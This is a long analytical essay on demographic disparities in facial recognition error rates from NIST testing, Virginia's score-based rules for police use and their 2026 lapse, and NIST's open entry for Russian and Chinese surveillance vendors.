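The table gives false match rates on mugshots for an algorithm from Imperial College London, one of the more accurate in the study. Parker (2020) quotes the two rates for Black people in *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*, a paper for the Security Industry Association, a trade group. The other rates come from Grother and colleagues.

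| Two different people, both | False match rate | Multiple of the rate for white men |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 0.01% | 1 |
| Black men | 0.025% | 2.5 |
| Black women | 0.1% | 10 |
| American Indian men | 0.47% | 47 |
| American Indian women | 0.68% | 68 |

The differences between countries were often larger. The Imperial algorithm wrongly matched 0.0046% of same-sex pairs of Polish people and 0.24% of same-sex pairs of Vietnamese people, about fifty times the rate. East Africans often had false match rates 100 times those of Eastern Europeans. Grother and colleagues compared this to using a two-digit PIN instead of a four-digit one. With most algorithms, women had two to five times as many false matches as men, and the oldest adults and youngest children had more than the middle-aged.

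High rates for particular groups are not inevitable. Several Chinese algorithms did not have the usual high rate for East Asian faces, and one of them, from Yitu, also did much better than most on West Africans. Craig Watson, a NIST manager interviewed in Scientific American's *How NIST Tested Facial Recognition Algorithms for Racial Bias*, thought that training on more Asian faces probably explained the results for East Asians. However, NIST did not know what data the developers had used. The few algorithms from South Asia did not do similarly well on South Asian faces.

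Most search software compares the probe with every face in the gallery, so it usually shows the same differences. If each comparison has a false match rate f, NIST gives the chance of at least one false match in a gallery of N people as 1 − (1 − f)^N. At the rates in the table, a search for a white man among 1,000 other white men would produce at least one false match 9.5% of the time, and a search for a Black woman among 1,000 other Black women would do so 63% of the time. Real search systems use much stricter thresholds, at which the chance is close to N × f, so a tenfold difference in f leads to about a tenfold difference in the chance of a false match.

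A person's risk of a false match also depends on how many similar people are in a mixed gallery. A group that police arrest more often will make up more of a mugshot gallery, so its members may face more false matches even if the algorithm has the same false match rate for every group.

A minority of search algorithms work differently, and some of these had no detectable difference in false positives between groups. Grother and colleagues name six developers, including NEC and Idemia. On many measures, NEC's algorithm was also the most accurate NIST had tested.

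### Misses

Miss rates differed much less between groups, usually by a factor below three, and followed a different pattern. In mugshots, Black people had the lowest miss rates, and Asian and American Indian people had the highest. In border photographs, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had the highest rates.

The photography probably explains much of this reversal. NIST staff found dark-skinned faces underexposed against bright backgrounds in the border pictures. Mugshots follow standards that NIST began drafting in the 1990s with both dark and light skin in mind. Better cameras and lighting at the border should therefore reduce the gap in misses, but they would do less to reduce the gap in false matches, which was wide even in good portraits.

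Misses are also usually easier to correct. If a passport gate fails to match a traveller, they can try again, but a false match in a search for visa fraud can lead to detention or deportation.

### The case for a halt

Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union said the study showed why governments should immediately stop using face recognition (Harwell, 2019, *Federal study confirms racial bias of many facial-recognition systems*). Buolamwini called it a "comprehensive rebuttal" to people who doubted that algorithms could be biased. Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, cited the study to support a ban.

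The study supports the claim that most algorithms produced more false matches for some groups, but some accounts claimed more. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that police used all 189 algorithms and that the software misidentified Asian American and African American men 100 times as often as white men. The algorithms were prototypes, and the factor of 100 was an extreme, compared with 2.5 for Black men in the table.

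Privacy SOS, a civil liberties site, called the results a best case because NIST had used standardised photographs, and predicted that surveillance footage would make the disparities worse. The border results make this plausible for misses, but it remains a guess for false matches because NIST tested no surveillance video or pictures from the internet.

### The case that the best systems are fair enough

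*The Critics Were Wrong* (2020), by Michael McLaughlin and Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, interprets the same data favorably. It concedes that most algorithms did better on men and on people with lighter skin, but argues that governments should buy only the best algorithms, which had minimal differences between groups. It cites 17 leading verification algorithms that missed at most 0.49% of Black women and 0.85% of white men.

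Those figures are for misses, where the differences were already small. For false matches, they report that more than half of the 17 had rates of 0.03% or less for Black men, Asian men and white women, at a threshold that gave white men 0.01%. That still allows a threefold difference, and the comparison leaves out Black and Asian women. At a stricter threshold, they say, several algorithms had rates of up to 0.003% for Black or Asian women and 0.001% for white men. These gaps are much smaller than those in the table, but they still exist.

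Parker argues that large ratios can exaggerate small risks. Only 4 of 116 algorithms had a false match rate above 1% for any group in the mugshots. This is a fair point about a single identity check, where an impostor of the same sex and race will usually fail if the rate is 0.1%, but it is a poor defence of searches in large galleries.

The six developers without detectable differences are better evidence for the industry's case, and Parker notes that they included suppliers to the FBI and to Customs and Border Protection (CBP). A buyer who chose one of their tested search algorithms could largely avoid the problem, at least with good mugshots. But CBP still used an older version of NEC's algorithm at the time, and no national standard prevented a police force from choosing a worse product.

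Parker also quotes NIST's statement that differences in false positives are "immaterial" in police investigations that produce a list of candidates. But the same passage of NIST's report cites evidence that the people who review these lists often do badly, and that their accuracy can depend on their own race and sex and those of the people pictured. Parker wrote that American police had used the technology for over a decade without a known mistaken arrest, but by March 2026 there were at least nine known cases.

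Parker does identify a real puzzle in the results for Somalia. One leading algorithm had a false match rate of about 1% for Somalis and 0.07% for neighbouring Ethiopians, so Parker suspects labelling errors or differences in how officials took the photographs. NIST had considered a small sample as an explanation and rejected it, because it had made more than 1.7 million comparisons of Somali men. It also rejected labelling errors, because the rate was high even when it compared Somalis with Ethiopians, and those matches are unlikely to be one person recorded under two names. Most of the Somali women wore headdresses that covered their hair and ears, but the men almost never did. NIST could not explain the result.

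The industry also preferred to report accuracy rates rather than error rates. The Security Industry Association's *What Science Really Says About Facial Recognition Accuracy and Bias Concerns* (2021) says many leading products are more than 99.7% accurate overall, and the top 100 algorithms are more than 97.25% accurate even for the worst-served of 50 groups. An algorithm with exactly those scores would make errors about nine times as often for the worst-served group as overall.

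ITIF complained that critics refused to say how accurate would be accurate enough, but according to Grother and colleagues, nobody had formally specified a tolerable difference for any use of biometrics. They also refused to average results across algorithms, which they compared to averaging the temperatures of Montreal and Miami. A police force uses one algorithm, and they advised finding out how that one performs on the force's own images.

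### What changed

NIST acknowledged that its tests had given developers little reason to fix the problem. It had sent them data on demographic differences since 2017, but their main incentive was to reduce misses across the whole population. NIST therefore planned to report results in a way that would push developers towards equal false positive rates across groups.

NIST then needed a single number for how much error rates differed between groups. According to Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias*, the leading candidate was the worst group's error rate divided by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates, so that a score of 1 means parity. This measure can give a more accurate algorithm a worse score. An algorithm with false match rates of 0.001% and 0.01% for two groups scores about 3.2, while one with 1% for both scores 1, although it makes far more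 false matches for both groups. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, the current results page, avoids relying on the ratio alone by also listing the best and worst rates by region of birth.

Some developers began to compete on these figures. In June 2024 Paravision compared itself with the 25 vendors that had the lowest overall miss rates. According to Biometric Update's *Paravision emphasizes importance of FMR Max in fight against biometric bias*, the next-best vendor's false match rate for its worst-served group was more than five times Paravision's.

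Almost seven years after the original study, Singal described the demographic disparities in NIST's September 2026 verification results as persistent. Such disparities can persist even as algorithms improve. If an algorithm's false match rate falls tenfold for every group, far fewer people are falsely matched, but the ratio between the groups stays the same.

Uses that the study stopped are harder to find. San Francisco, Oakland, Somerville and Brookline banned face recognition by public officials before the study appeared. CBP kept its system and planned an upgrade. Virginia later allowed police to use face recognition only if the software met a minimum score across demographic groups, and British testers found similar disparities in software used by British police. The study seems to have changed the software that governments wanted and the standards they set for it more than whether they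 used face recognition.

### "Accurate or not"

Stanley raised a second objection in 2019 that better software could not answer. He told Harwell that face recognition, "accurate or not", could enable "undetectable, persistent, and suspicionless surveillance on an unprecedented scale". ITIF suspected that critics who would not say how accurate the technology needed to be opposed it for other reasons. Many openly did, including Fight for the Future, which had begun its campaign for a ban five months before the study came out.

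Error rates don't measure this harm because they count only wrong answers. Suppose police photograph a protest march and search a national gallery for every face. If the software correctly names every marcher who is in the gallery and returns nobody for the rest, its miss rate and false positive rate are both zero, a perfect result by NIST's measures. People may still become afraid to march because police can identify them.

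Equal error rates would not remove the danger of face recognition. Fewer false matches for Black women would spare some of them a wrongful stop, but would also make the software more useful to anyone who wanted to track Black women. Developers usually try to fix unequal error rates by collecting more photographs of the groups for whom their software is less accurate, which reduces those groups' privacy. Yitu said in 2017 that its training data included about a billion photographs of Chinese nationals.

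Error rates also leave out the benefits of face recognition. A biometrics trade association responded to the study by pointing out that the technology could identify missing children who don't know their own names, according to Biometric Update's *Biometrics group comes out swinging after NIST face scan report*. Finding such a child and identifying a peaceful protester each count as one correct match in a table of error rates. To tell them apart, an overseer would need a record of whom the police searched for and why. The FBI logged more than 390,000 face searches between 2011 and the end of 2019, but NIST tests the software and doesn't examine why it is used.

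## Virginia's law: a test score as a condition for police use

In 2021 Virginia barred its local police from using face recognition unless the legislature passed a law allowing it. The legislature passed one a year later, with a NIST score among its conditions. The permission lasted four years, and hardly any police department used it.

### From a near-ban to a minimum score

Before 2021, Virginia's police could use face recognition without telling local or state leaders, according to Security Magazine's *Virginia's bill to ban facial recognition technology*. Police in Norfolk and Virginia Beach had tried Clearview AI. Lawmakers voted unanimously to stop this, and the Virginia General Assembly's *Facial recognition technology; authorization of use by local law-enforcement agencies, etc* (2021) became law that April.

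The 2021 act barred local and campus police from buying or deploying face recognition unless a statute expressly authorised it. Any such statute would have to keep the system under the police department's exclusive control and require a warrant for access to its data. Biometric Update's *Virginia facial recognition ban a signature away from being banned* notes that the act did not apply to the State Police. John Jones, who ran the state's sheriffs' association, complained that the act froze police use, whereas earlier versions of the bill would have let each locality decide.

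The near-ban took effect in July 2021 and lasted a year. Lawmakers had become worried about its effect on public safety, according to the Security Industry Association's *Virginia's New Rules for Facial Recognition and What They Mean* (2022). In the House, 31 Republicans and 23 Democrats voted for the bill to replace it, as did 11 Republicans and 16 Democrats in the Senate. Every senator in the Legislative Black Caucus voted for it, even though NIST had reported in 2019 that false match rates were higher for Black people.

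The new act, the Virginia General Assembly's *Facial recognition technology; authorized uses* (2022), gave the state's purchasing office the job of approving software. An algorithm needed a true positive rate of at least 98% on one or more NIST datasets relevant to its use. It also had to show "minimal performance variations" across race, skin tone, ethnicity or gender. Vendors had to supply independent NIST results every year to stay approved.

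Most of the act's limits had nothing to do with accuracy:

- Police could search only for 14 listed purposes, such as identifying a suspect, a victim, a missing person or someone in lawful detention.
- They could not cite a match in an affidavit to establish probable cause for a search or arrest warrant, though courts could admit a match as evidence of innocence.
- They could not track an identified person's movements through a public space in real time, or build a face database from live video.
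- They could add someone's picture to a company's database only for a listed purpose, and the company could keep it afterwards only for audits or where the law required.
- A department had to notify its local government 30 days before buying the technology.
- It also had to keep a history of every search and publish yearly figures on the number of searches, the offences under investigation and the demographics of the people searched for.
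- An operator who searched for any other purpose committed a misdemeanour, and a second violation meant dismissal.

These rules dealt with matters that NIST doesn't measure, including why police search for someone. But the listed purposes were broad, and reasonable suspicion of any crime, however minor, was enough. The ban on real-time tracking applied to people police had already identified and did not plainly forbid a single scan of a crowd against a watchlist. Police could also use a match to choose a suspect, as long as they based the warrant on other evidence.

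### What the 98% measured

A true positive rate of 98% is a miss rate of 2%. How hard that is to achieve depends on the threshold, which the act did not specify. With no threshold, the best algorithms of early 2020 missed about 0.1%, a twentieth of what Virginia would allow. At a strict threshold, they missed 4% to 7% and would have failed.

Virginia used the easier measure. The Virginia Department of General Services' *DPS Directive* (2025), which lists the approved algorithms, scores searches by how often the right person ranked first, with no threshold. An algorithm could qualify with 98% on either three of NIST's search datasets or five verification datasets, so a developer could get approval for police searches without a good search score.

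The directive was stricter than the act because it asked for more than one dataset. It also told police to confirm with the vendor that the version they were using was the one that had met the standard. This helped guard against the mistake Customs and Border Protection had made when it cited the rank of an algorithm it was not yet using.

The larger gap was in false positives. A score taken with no threshold doesn't measure how often the software would match a stranger, and the act set no maximum for such errors. Biometric Update's *Studies show US police facial recognition use is advancing without thinking through harms* describes a law review paper that made this point. The paper's lead author was a director in the state's public defender's office.

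### The case against a magic number

*When it Comes to Facial Recognition, There is No Such Thing as…* (Gerchick and Cagle, 2024), by two staff members of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), uses a 98% rule as its example of what legislators should avoid. Gerchick and Cagle first discuss the list of candidates the software returns, which police often set to include many faces, sometimes hundreds. A test can count a search as a success if the right person appears anywhere in the list, but an officer may still pick somebody else from it.

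This objection applies more to the act, which set no minimum rank for the right person, than to the state's directive, whose search scores counted only searches that ranked the right person first. But a department could still have approved software return a long list of candidates, and no NIST score measures how well its officers choose from that list.

The second objection concerns race. An algorithm from NEC found more than 98% of people in some of NIST's tests, but in others its false positive rate for Black men was more than three times that for white men. NIST had also named NEC among six developers whose search algorithms showed no detectable difference between groups, which makes it an awkward example. The two results may come from different NEC algorithms or different trials, so a buyer can't rely on the company's name.

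Gerchick and Cagle also cite a much larger gap in verification. One algorithm's false match rate for women over 65 born in West Africa was 3,000 times its rate for men aged 20 to 35 born in Eastern Europe.

Virginia's second condition, on variations between groups, could have excluded such software. But lawmakers did not define "minimal" or specify whether the condition covered misses, false matches or both. The purchasing office's directive repeats the phrase without giving a number, so a vendor or defence lawyer could not tell from it whether a threefold gap was too large.

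The 98% requirement did not by itself protect against low accuracy for one demographic group, because the score could be an average. Suppose a tenth of all searches are for members of one group, and the software finds only 90% of them. If it finds 98.9% of everybody else, its overall score is still 98%. The Virginia Commonwealth's Attorneys' Services Council's *2026 Legislative Update* (2026), written to train prosecutors and police, describes the law as requiring 98% "across all demographic groups". That rule would have excluded the software in this example, but it is not in the text the legislature enacted.

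Before the law took effect, other critics objected in a joint letter, ACLU of Virginia's *Oppose Expanding the Surveillance State* (2022), that NIST's laboratory methods did not reflect police use in the field. They also pointed out that the law relied on police departments to report their own unauthorised searches, and had no way to hold a department to account if it left out data.

The state's list of approved algorithms included one from Clearview AI, whose service searches the company's own collection of web photographs. That service probably would not have met the 2021 act's requirement of exclusive police control. The 2022 act dropped that requirement, and a test score could not ensure such control.

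### The supporters' reply

Supporters of the 2022 act stressed how strict it was. The Security Industry Association called it "the most stringent law in the country" on police use of the technology. Scott Surovell, the Democratic senator and defence attorney who introduced the bill, told VPM News that Virginia "basically had zero standards on facial recognition technology".

The description was fair for the State Police, because the 2021 act had left them out and the new act gave them their first limits. For local police, the new act loosened the rules, since it replaced a near-ban. It could be the strictest law only among those that allowed police to use face recognition, and much of its strictness came from the limits on searches, warrants and tracking, which lawmakers could have enacted without mentioning NIST.

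It is hard to tell how many votes the score condition won. Concern about public safety seems to have been the main reason for lifting the ban. The condition probably helped because lawmakers could point to it when answering complaints about racial bias. It also referred to a federal test, so they did not have to set up their own.

### Almost no searches

The act required the Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services to analyse the figures that police published and recommend improvements. No police department had reported any use in 2023 or 2024, so the department's *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies* (2025) had no figures to analyse and made no recommendations.

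They then surveyed 199 local and campus police departments to find out why. The survey asked about any use of a face recognition service, including one run by another agency or a company. Of the 154 departments with usable answers, 151 said they had not used one. Of those 151 departments, 132 had not even considered it, and they gave these reasons:

| Reason for not considering face recognition | Departments |
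|---|---|
| No money | 67 |
| Never thought about it | 57 |
| Not enough staff | 37 |
| Not useful for their investigations | 22 |
| Other reasons | 11 |
| Difficulty meeting the reporting requirements | 5 |
| Difficulty meeting the State Police's model policy | 3 |

Departments could give more than one reason. The other 19 had considered the technology and decided against it, 13 of them for lack of money.

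Few departments blamed the rules, though one agency's comment suggests that changes in the law also put people off. The respondent called the legal requirements "a moving target" and refused to spend taxpayers' money while the legislature might change them again. The survey can't show how much doubts about accuracy mattered, because they were not among the answer choices. One department mentioned accuracy, along with cost, in a written comment.

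None of the three departments that had used face recognition had reported it. Two said that reporting could jeopardise ongoing investigations, which the law accepted as a reason to withhold data. The third did not know that it had to report. The numbers are small, but they support the critics' warning about self-reporting. Another 35 departments did not answer the survey, so more may have used the technology.

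The Virginia State Police are a better test of whether a good score leads to use, because they already had the software. It came from DataWorks Plus and ran NIST-tested algorithms from Rank One Computing, now ROC. The State Police reported no searches in 2022, 2023 or 2024. They stopped using the product in March 2024 and had not replaced it by the time of their *Facial Recognition Technology Annual Report 2025* (2025), which again reports zero searches.

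Police in Bristol, a city of under 20,000 people on the Tennessee border, did adopt face recognition under the law. They began using Clearview AI in June 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Virginia police dept. launches facial recognition program under strict oversight*. The state had approved the algorithm, and the department accessed it through an account with the data company LexisNexis. Only two employees could run searches. The police chief, D. Byron Ashbrook II, wanted faster leads for detectives and said they should treat a match like an anonymous tip.

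In Bristol the NIST score worked as the legislature intended, because the department could not lawfully have used Clearview without it. But the score alone did not lead police to use the service. The chief still had to want it and find a way to get it, and most departments lacked the money, staff or interest.

### What lapsed on 1 July 2026

The final clause of the 2022 act ended all of its provisions on 1 July 2026. The act had rewritten the sections of the state code on local and campus police and created a new section for the State Police, so its expiry had different effects:

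| Police | Until 1 July 2026 | From 1 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Local | Could use approved software for 14 purposes | Need express permission in a new statute |
| Campus | Could use approved software for 14 purposes | Need express permission in a new statute |
| State | Could use approved software for 14 purposes | The section lapses, with no earlier version to return |

The official code confirms the change for campus police. The Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; approval; penalty*, in the version dated 17 July 2026, lists the 2022 rules as effective until 1 July and the 2021 near-ban as effective from then on. Pocket Law's *Facial recognition technology; approval* (2021) reproduces the matching 2021 text for local police, which also exempts commercial airports. The history of the State Police section, the Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; authorized uses*,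 lists only the 2022 act.

The legislature does not appear to have passed a replacement. The Virginia Commonwealth's Attorneys' Services Council lists the act among the 2022 bills expiring in 2026, and none of the new laws in its update concerns face recognition. The 98% rule and the condition on demographic differences therefore lapsed for all three kinds of police, along with the list of purposes, the reporting duties, the criminal penalties, and the bans on real-time tracking and on using a match to establish probable cause.

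For local and campus police, the old near-ban is stricter than the 2022 act it has now replaced. Bristol's department appears to need a new statute to continue its searches, however well Clearview scores at NIST. The act's expiry removed both the State Police's express permission and the limits that came with it. The near-ban has no rule about using matches in warrant applications. If a federal agency gives a local department a match, the 2022 act no longer prevents an officer from citing it in a warrant application.

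## Top-ranked companies and state surveillance in Russia and China

Virginia used NIST scores to restrict what its police could buy. Other governments can consult the same scores without accepting any restrictions. Developers from any country may enter the test, and since 2017 Russian and Chinese companies have taken many of the top places. Some of these companies supply police who use face recognition against protesters or ethnic minorities.

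### NtechLab and the MegaFace contest

NtechLab, a Russian start-up founded in 2015, became known that year through MegaFace, a contest run by the University of Washington. The contest tested whether software that did well on small benchmarks could still pick out a face among a million strangers. The organisers collected a million photographs of 690,572 people, which any team could download. In each trial, they gave an algorithm one photograph of a person and hid another among the million. The algorithm succeeded if it ranked the hidden photograph first. Some algorithms that had scored above 95% on Labeled Faces in the Wild, the usual academic benchmark, scored only 35% to 75% against a million strangers, according to *The MegaFace Benchmark* (2015).

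The contest used two sets of probes. NtechLab came first on the celebrity set with 73%. Google came first on the other with 75%, according to the University of Washington's *How well do facial recognition algorithms cope with a million strangers* (2016). Google had trained its software on more than 500 million photographs and NtechLab on 18 million, so NtechLab's result was remarkable for a new company. It was weaker evidence than a NIST score, though, because the teams held the test images themselves. Biometric Update's *Russian startup tops UW facial recognition challenge* reports that NtechLab soon announced plans for commercial products.

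In February 2016 NtechLab launched FindFace, a website that matched a photograph of a stranger to profiles on VK, a Russian social network. It had more than a million visitors by May. Users of an online forum used it to find and publish the identities of pornographic actresses and women they believed to be sex workers. NtechLab ended the public search in 2018 and concentrated on selling to governments and businesses.

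American government tests added to NtechLab's reputation. The company came first in a NIST ranking in 2017, and that autumn it won two of the three categories in a prize contest that NIST ran with IARPA, the intelligence research agency.

### Moscow's cameras and the arrest of Nikolay Glukhin

That year, Moscow built NtechLab's algorithm into its camera network. More than 3,000 of the city's cameras had live face recognition by September 2017, and the city added such cameras to the metro the following spring, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023). Officials presented the system as a way to catch criminals and terrorists. During the 2018 World Cup, police in several Russian cities used NtechLab's software to detain more than 180 people whose faces were in their databases.

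In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, a protester who was facing prison. Police found pictures of the journey on the messaging service Telegram, identified him, and arrested him in the metro a week later. A Russian court fined him for demonstrating without giving notice.

The police file on Glukhin did not mention face recognition, and Russian law did not require officers to record its use. The European Court of Human Rights nevertheless accepted that the police had used it, since the government offered no other explanation of how they had found him so quickly. In July 2023 the court ruled that Russia had violated his rights to private life and free expression. It found that using face recognition to identify and arrest peaceful protesters could frighten others out of protesting, and that nothing about Glukhin's protest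 justified using it.

Cocito (2024), in *Glukhin v. Russia*, points out that the court did not find face recognition incompatible with fundamental rights. It required detailed rules and strong safeguards, above all for live use. A state that wrote such rules might still be able to search for some protesters lawfully. The ruling was unlikely to change anything in Moscow, because Russia had ceased to be a party to the European Convention on Human Rights in September 2022.

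No accuracy requirement would have protected Glukhin, because the police arrested the man they were looking for. The case concerned the conduct of the police, so it doesn't establish that NtechLab's algorithm made the match. But the company's role in Moscow's network is well documented, and the European Union has since imposed sanctions on it over the surveillance of protesters. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) lists NtechLab among the developers that submitted new verification software in the months before March 2020, by which time its software had been part of the Moscow system for more than two years.

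### Five Chinese companies and Xinjiang

Chinese companies did even better in the rankings. In June 2018 Yitu came first in verification for the second year in a row and Megvii came fifth, according to Biometric Update's *YITU takes top spot on NIST Facial Recognition Vendor Test leaderboard*. Chinese companies, including Yitu and SenseTime, took the top five places in another NIST assessment that year, according to the South China Morning Post's *How the US plans to crack down on Chinese facial recognition tech*. In September 2019 Hikvision, which makes surveillance cameras, came first on a set of photographs taken in uncontrolled conditions.

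A month later the US Commerce Department put all four on its Entity List, which restricts exports to foreign organisations that it considers a threat to American security or foreign policy. It also listed Dahua, Hikvision's main rival in cameras. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019) named 28 organisations, 20 of them police bodies in Xinjiang, the region in western China where most Uyghurs live. It said all 28 had been "implicated in human rights violations and abuses" in a campaign of repression, mass arbitrary detention and high-technology surveillance against Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities. According to the notice, the police bodies were carrying out this campaign and the companies were "enabling" it. China denies mistreating these groups.

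The rule applies this finding to all the companies together and does not describe what each one supplied. It lists two addresses for Dahua in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, which show that the company had a presence there but not what it did. It contains nothing about Yitu, SenseTime or Hikvision beyond the shared finding.

IPVM, a trade publication on video surveillance, later found a Huawei report on a test of Megvii's software with Huawei's hardware. The functions tested included a "Uyghur alert", according to Biometric Update's *Huawei accused of using ethnicity-based biometrics to develop alert for Chinese authorities*. This is evidence that the two companies tested software for picking out members of an ethnic group, but not that police in Xinjiang used it. NIST's face recognition test has no such task, so a good score doesn't indicate whether a company also sells software that sorts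 people by ethnicity.

The United States has since added to these measures and sometimes reversed them. In May 2020 it put CloudWalk, another face recognition company, on the Entity List over Xinjiang, according to Biometric Update's *Biometrics providers among Chinese companies added to U.S. Entity List*. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition, digital ID firms land on DOD's list* reports that the Pentagon added Yitu and Megvii to its list of Chinese military companies in 2024 but removed Megvii a year later.

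### Still in the test

When the Commerce Department listed the companies, its secretary, Wilbur Ross, said the aim was to ensure that American technologies "are not used to repress defenseless minority populations" (Radio Free Asia, *US Blacklists 28 Chinese Entities Citing Rights Abuses in Xinjiang*). NIST, which is part of the same department, continued to test the companies' software for free. The two policies did not formally conflict, because the Entity List restricts what others may send to a company, while NIST was receiving software and publishing scores.

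Dahua and SenseTime both had new search algorithms in the December 2020 results. By February 2021, SenseTime and NEC had a clear lead in searches of 12 million mugshots. Grother and colleagues found that these two companies' algorithms missed 3% to 5% of the people they should have found when the threshold was set so that only one in a thousand people who weren't in the database produced a match. Every other algorithm missed more than 8%.

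SenseTime topped the search table in November 2021, days after it won approval to sell shares in Hong Kong, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview joins leaders in NIST face biometrics accuracy testing*. SenseTime and CloudWalk held the top two places in May 2022, according to Biometric Update's *Top performing developers steady in updated NIST facial recognition 1:N test results*. Megvii tied for first place in verification in March 2024. Two years later, CloudWalk was still among the most accurate developers in verification, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*, almost six years after the United States listed it.

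Export controls thus did not stop these companies from competing at the top of the field. The controls may still have had an effect, since nobody knows how the companies would have done with unrestricted access to American components. A laboratory can also train a good algorithm on far less hardware than a police force needs to run it on thousands of cameras.

### What the rankings were worth

Companies used their rankings in marketing. Chinese suppliers and state media presented the NIST results as proof of China's strength in face recognition, according to the South China Morning Post. NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) lets entrants use their results for their own purposes, provided they add a sentence saying that NIST does not endorse them.

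There is some evidence that customers cared about the rankings. According to Biometric Update's *Little overlap between NIST facial recognition testing leaders and U.S. government providers*, Yitu researcher Wu Shuang told Wired that both Chinese and international customers asked about the NIST test. By 2019 dozens of countries, including Singapore, Pakistan, Zimbabwe and Ecuador, had bought Chinese face recognition products for uses ranging from police body cameras to citywide surveillance. But a customer who asks about a score may buy for other reasons, such as price, and neither report links a particular police contract to a ranking.

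The best-documented government purchase based on NIST results was the US State Department's choice of Idemia's software in June 2018 to screen passport applications. The department cited the software's accuracy in the NIST test compared with other suppliers that were neither Russian nor Chinese. The scores evidently mattered to the department, but it did not buy from the top-ranked companies.

Moscow and Beijing would probably have bought from these companies even without the NIST results, at least in the case of the camera makers. Hikvision had more than 34,000 employees and Dahua more than 16,000, and both were world leaders in video surveillance, so Chinese police didn't need the test to learn about them. Critics had also linked Hikvision to surveillance in Xinjiang by June 2019, three months before its first place in the NIST test, so that result can't explain the company's work there.

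The argument is weaker for NtechLab, which was only months old when it beat Google at MegaFace. Officials in Moscow could have learned of the company from that result, but they could equally have learned of it from FindFace, which demonstrated the software on the faces of ordinary Russians and was far better known. Moscow might also have preferred a Russian supplier whatever the ranking. The order of events fits all of these explanations. A tender that awarded points for a NIST rank, or testimony from the officials who made the choice, would be better evidence.

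If the rankings did help companies win contracts, they were probably more useful abroad than at home. A large state has its own police photographs to test software on and domestic companies to favour. A smaller country that buys a surveillance system from overseas often has neither, so a score from the US government may be the most credible information it can get.

### The dispute over open entry

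In the spring of 2019 Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator from Hawaii, drafted a bill called the End Support of Digital Authoritarianism Act. It would have closed the NIST test to companies from China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and other countries that consistently violate human rights. The South China Morning Post obtained the draft through a freedom of information request. NIST declined to comment on the bill, but Linda Acierto, one of its congressional liaison officers, predicted in an internal email that "foreign bad actors" with access to the test would be a "recurring concern".

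The proposed ban did not take effect. NIST's January 2021 rules opened the test to developers from industry, research institutions and academia, with no condition about nationality or sanctions. In 2024 NIST invited "a global audience" of developers to its video test (*FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* (2024)). The entry requirement NIST added to the search test in October 2026 concerns accuracy.

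NIST has said little in public about why it admits companies that its own department has listed. Grother came closest to a justification in a general remark to Wired in 2019: "We try and bring sunlight and oxygen to the marketplace." Supporters of open entry can argue more specifically that the companies will develop their software whether or not NIST tests it, and that if NIST excludes them, the US government and the public lose a reliable source of information about what they can do.

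In the 2021 results, the two leading algorithms missed fairly few people until the threshold was so strict that only about one in 400 searches for someone not in the gallery returned a match. Grother and colleagues calculate that in a gallery of 12 million, this is roughly one false match in 5 billion comparisons. If SenseTime's software kept to that rate in a gallery of China's 1.4 billion people, about three-quarters of searches for someone not in it would correctly return nobody. The real figure would depend on the photographs and on how well the software told Chinese faces apart. Still, anyone could work out from a free public report that one of China's main suppliers was close to being able to search the whole country automatically.

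Open entry has also helped in less alarming ways. In 2019, test results for Chinese algorithms showed that high false match rates for East Asian faces were avoidable. Open entry also lets an American agency that refuses to buy from China see how much accuracy it gives up. An analyst named Gupta warned in the South China Morning Post that the loss of information from excluding Chinese researchers could be significant.

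The argument for excluding these companies is that NIST helps them as well as learning from them. They get a free trial on millions of photographs they could not otherwise use, and a result that carries the authority of the US government. NIST has also sent developers technical feedback between rounds. Even if none of this led a police force to buy anything, one could reasonably object to a US agency helping a company that the US government accuses of enabling mass detention.

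A rule based on nationality would be hard to write, though, because some of the strongest recent entrants come from countries that the Schatz draft did not name. In March 2024 the Emirati company G42 ranked second in verification at one threshold, and QazSmartVision.AI of Kazakhstan tied for the next place with the American company Paravision (Perala, 2024). Under the draft, somebody would have had to decide whether the United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan consistently violate human rights, and the State Department would have had to deal with the diplomatic consequences. A rule based on the Entity List would be simpler, since the government has already decided which companies belong on it. In July 2025 the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) proposed something similar for another programme, asking the FBI to check the Chinese companies on its list of certified biometric products against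 US sanctions and entity lists.

The US government has restricted entry to a face recognition contest before. NIST's *The Face Recognition Prize Challenge (FRPC 2017)* (2017) states that IARPA's rules made certain organisations ineligible. NtechLab was still able to enter, and it won two prizes in the same autumn that Moscow's cameras went live.

NIST could also keep testing listed companies but bar them from advertising the results. This would preserve the information and deny the companies some of the benefit, although NIST could enforce the ban only by refusing future entries. The ban would not bind Chinese state media, which never signed the agreement, and a salesperson could still point a customer to the public table.

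## The National Physical Laboratory and British police

NIST publishes its scores, whereas Britain's National Physical Laboratory (NPL) tests face recognition under contract to the police and the Home Office, the interior ministry, which see the results first. NPL's 2023 test of live face recognition helped two police forces resume using it on the street. Its later test of the face search on the Police National Database found a severe bias, and police chiefs knew about it for more than a year before the public did.

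### Volunteers in the crowd

In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live face recognition unlawfully, partly because the force had not properly considered whether the technology might discriminate, as British equality law requires of public bodies. According to Computer Weekly's *UK police double down on ‘improved’ facial recognition*, the supplier, NEC, had refused to give the force details of its system, so the force could not fully assess it.

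South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police then commissioned NPL to test the software. According to Science & Technology in Policing's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023), they already knew from NIST's results that the algorithm performed well and wanted to know how it performed in use.

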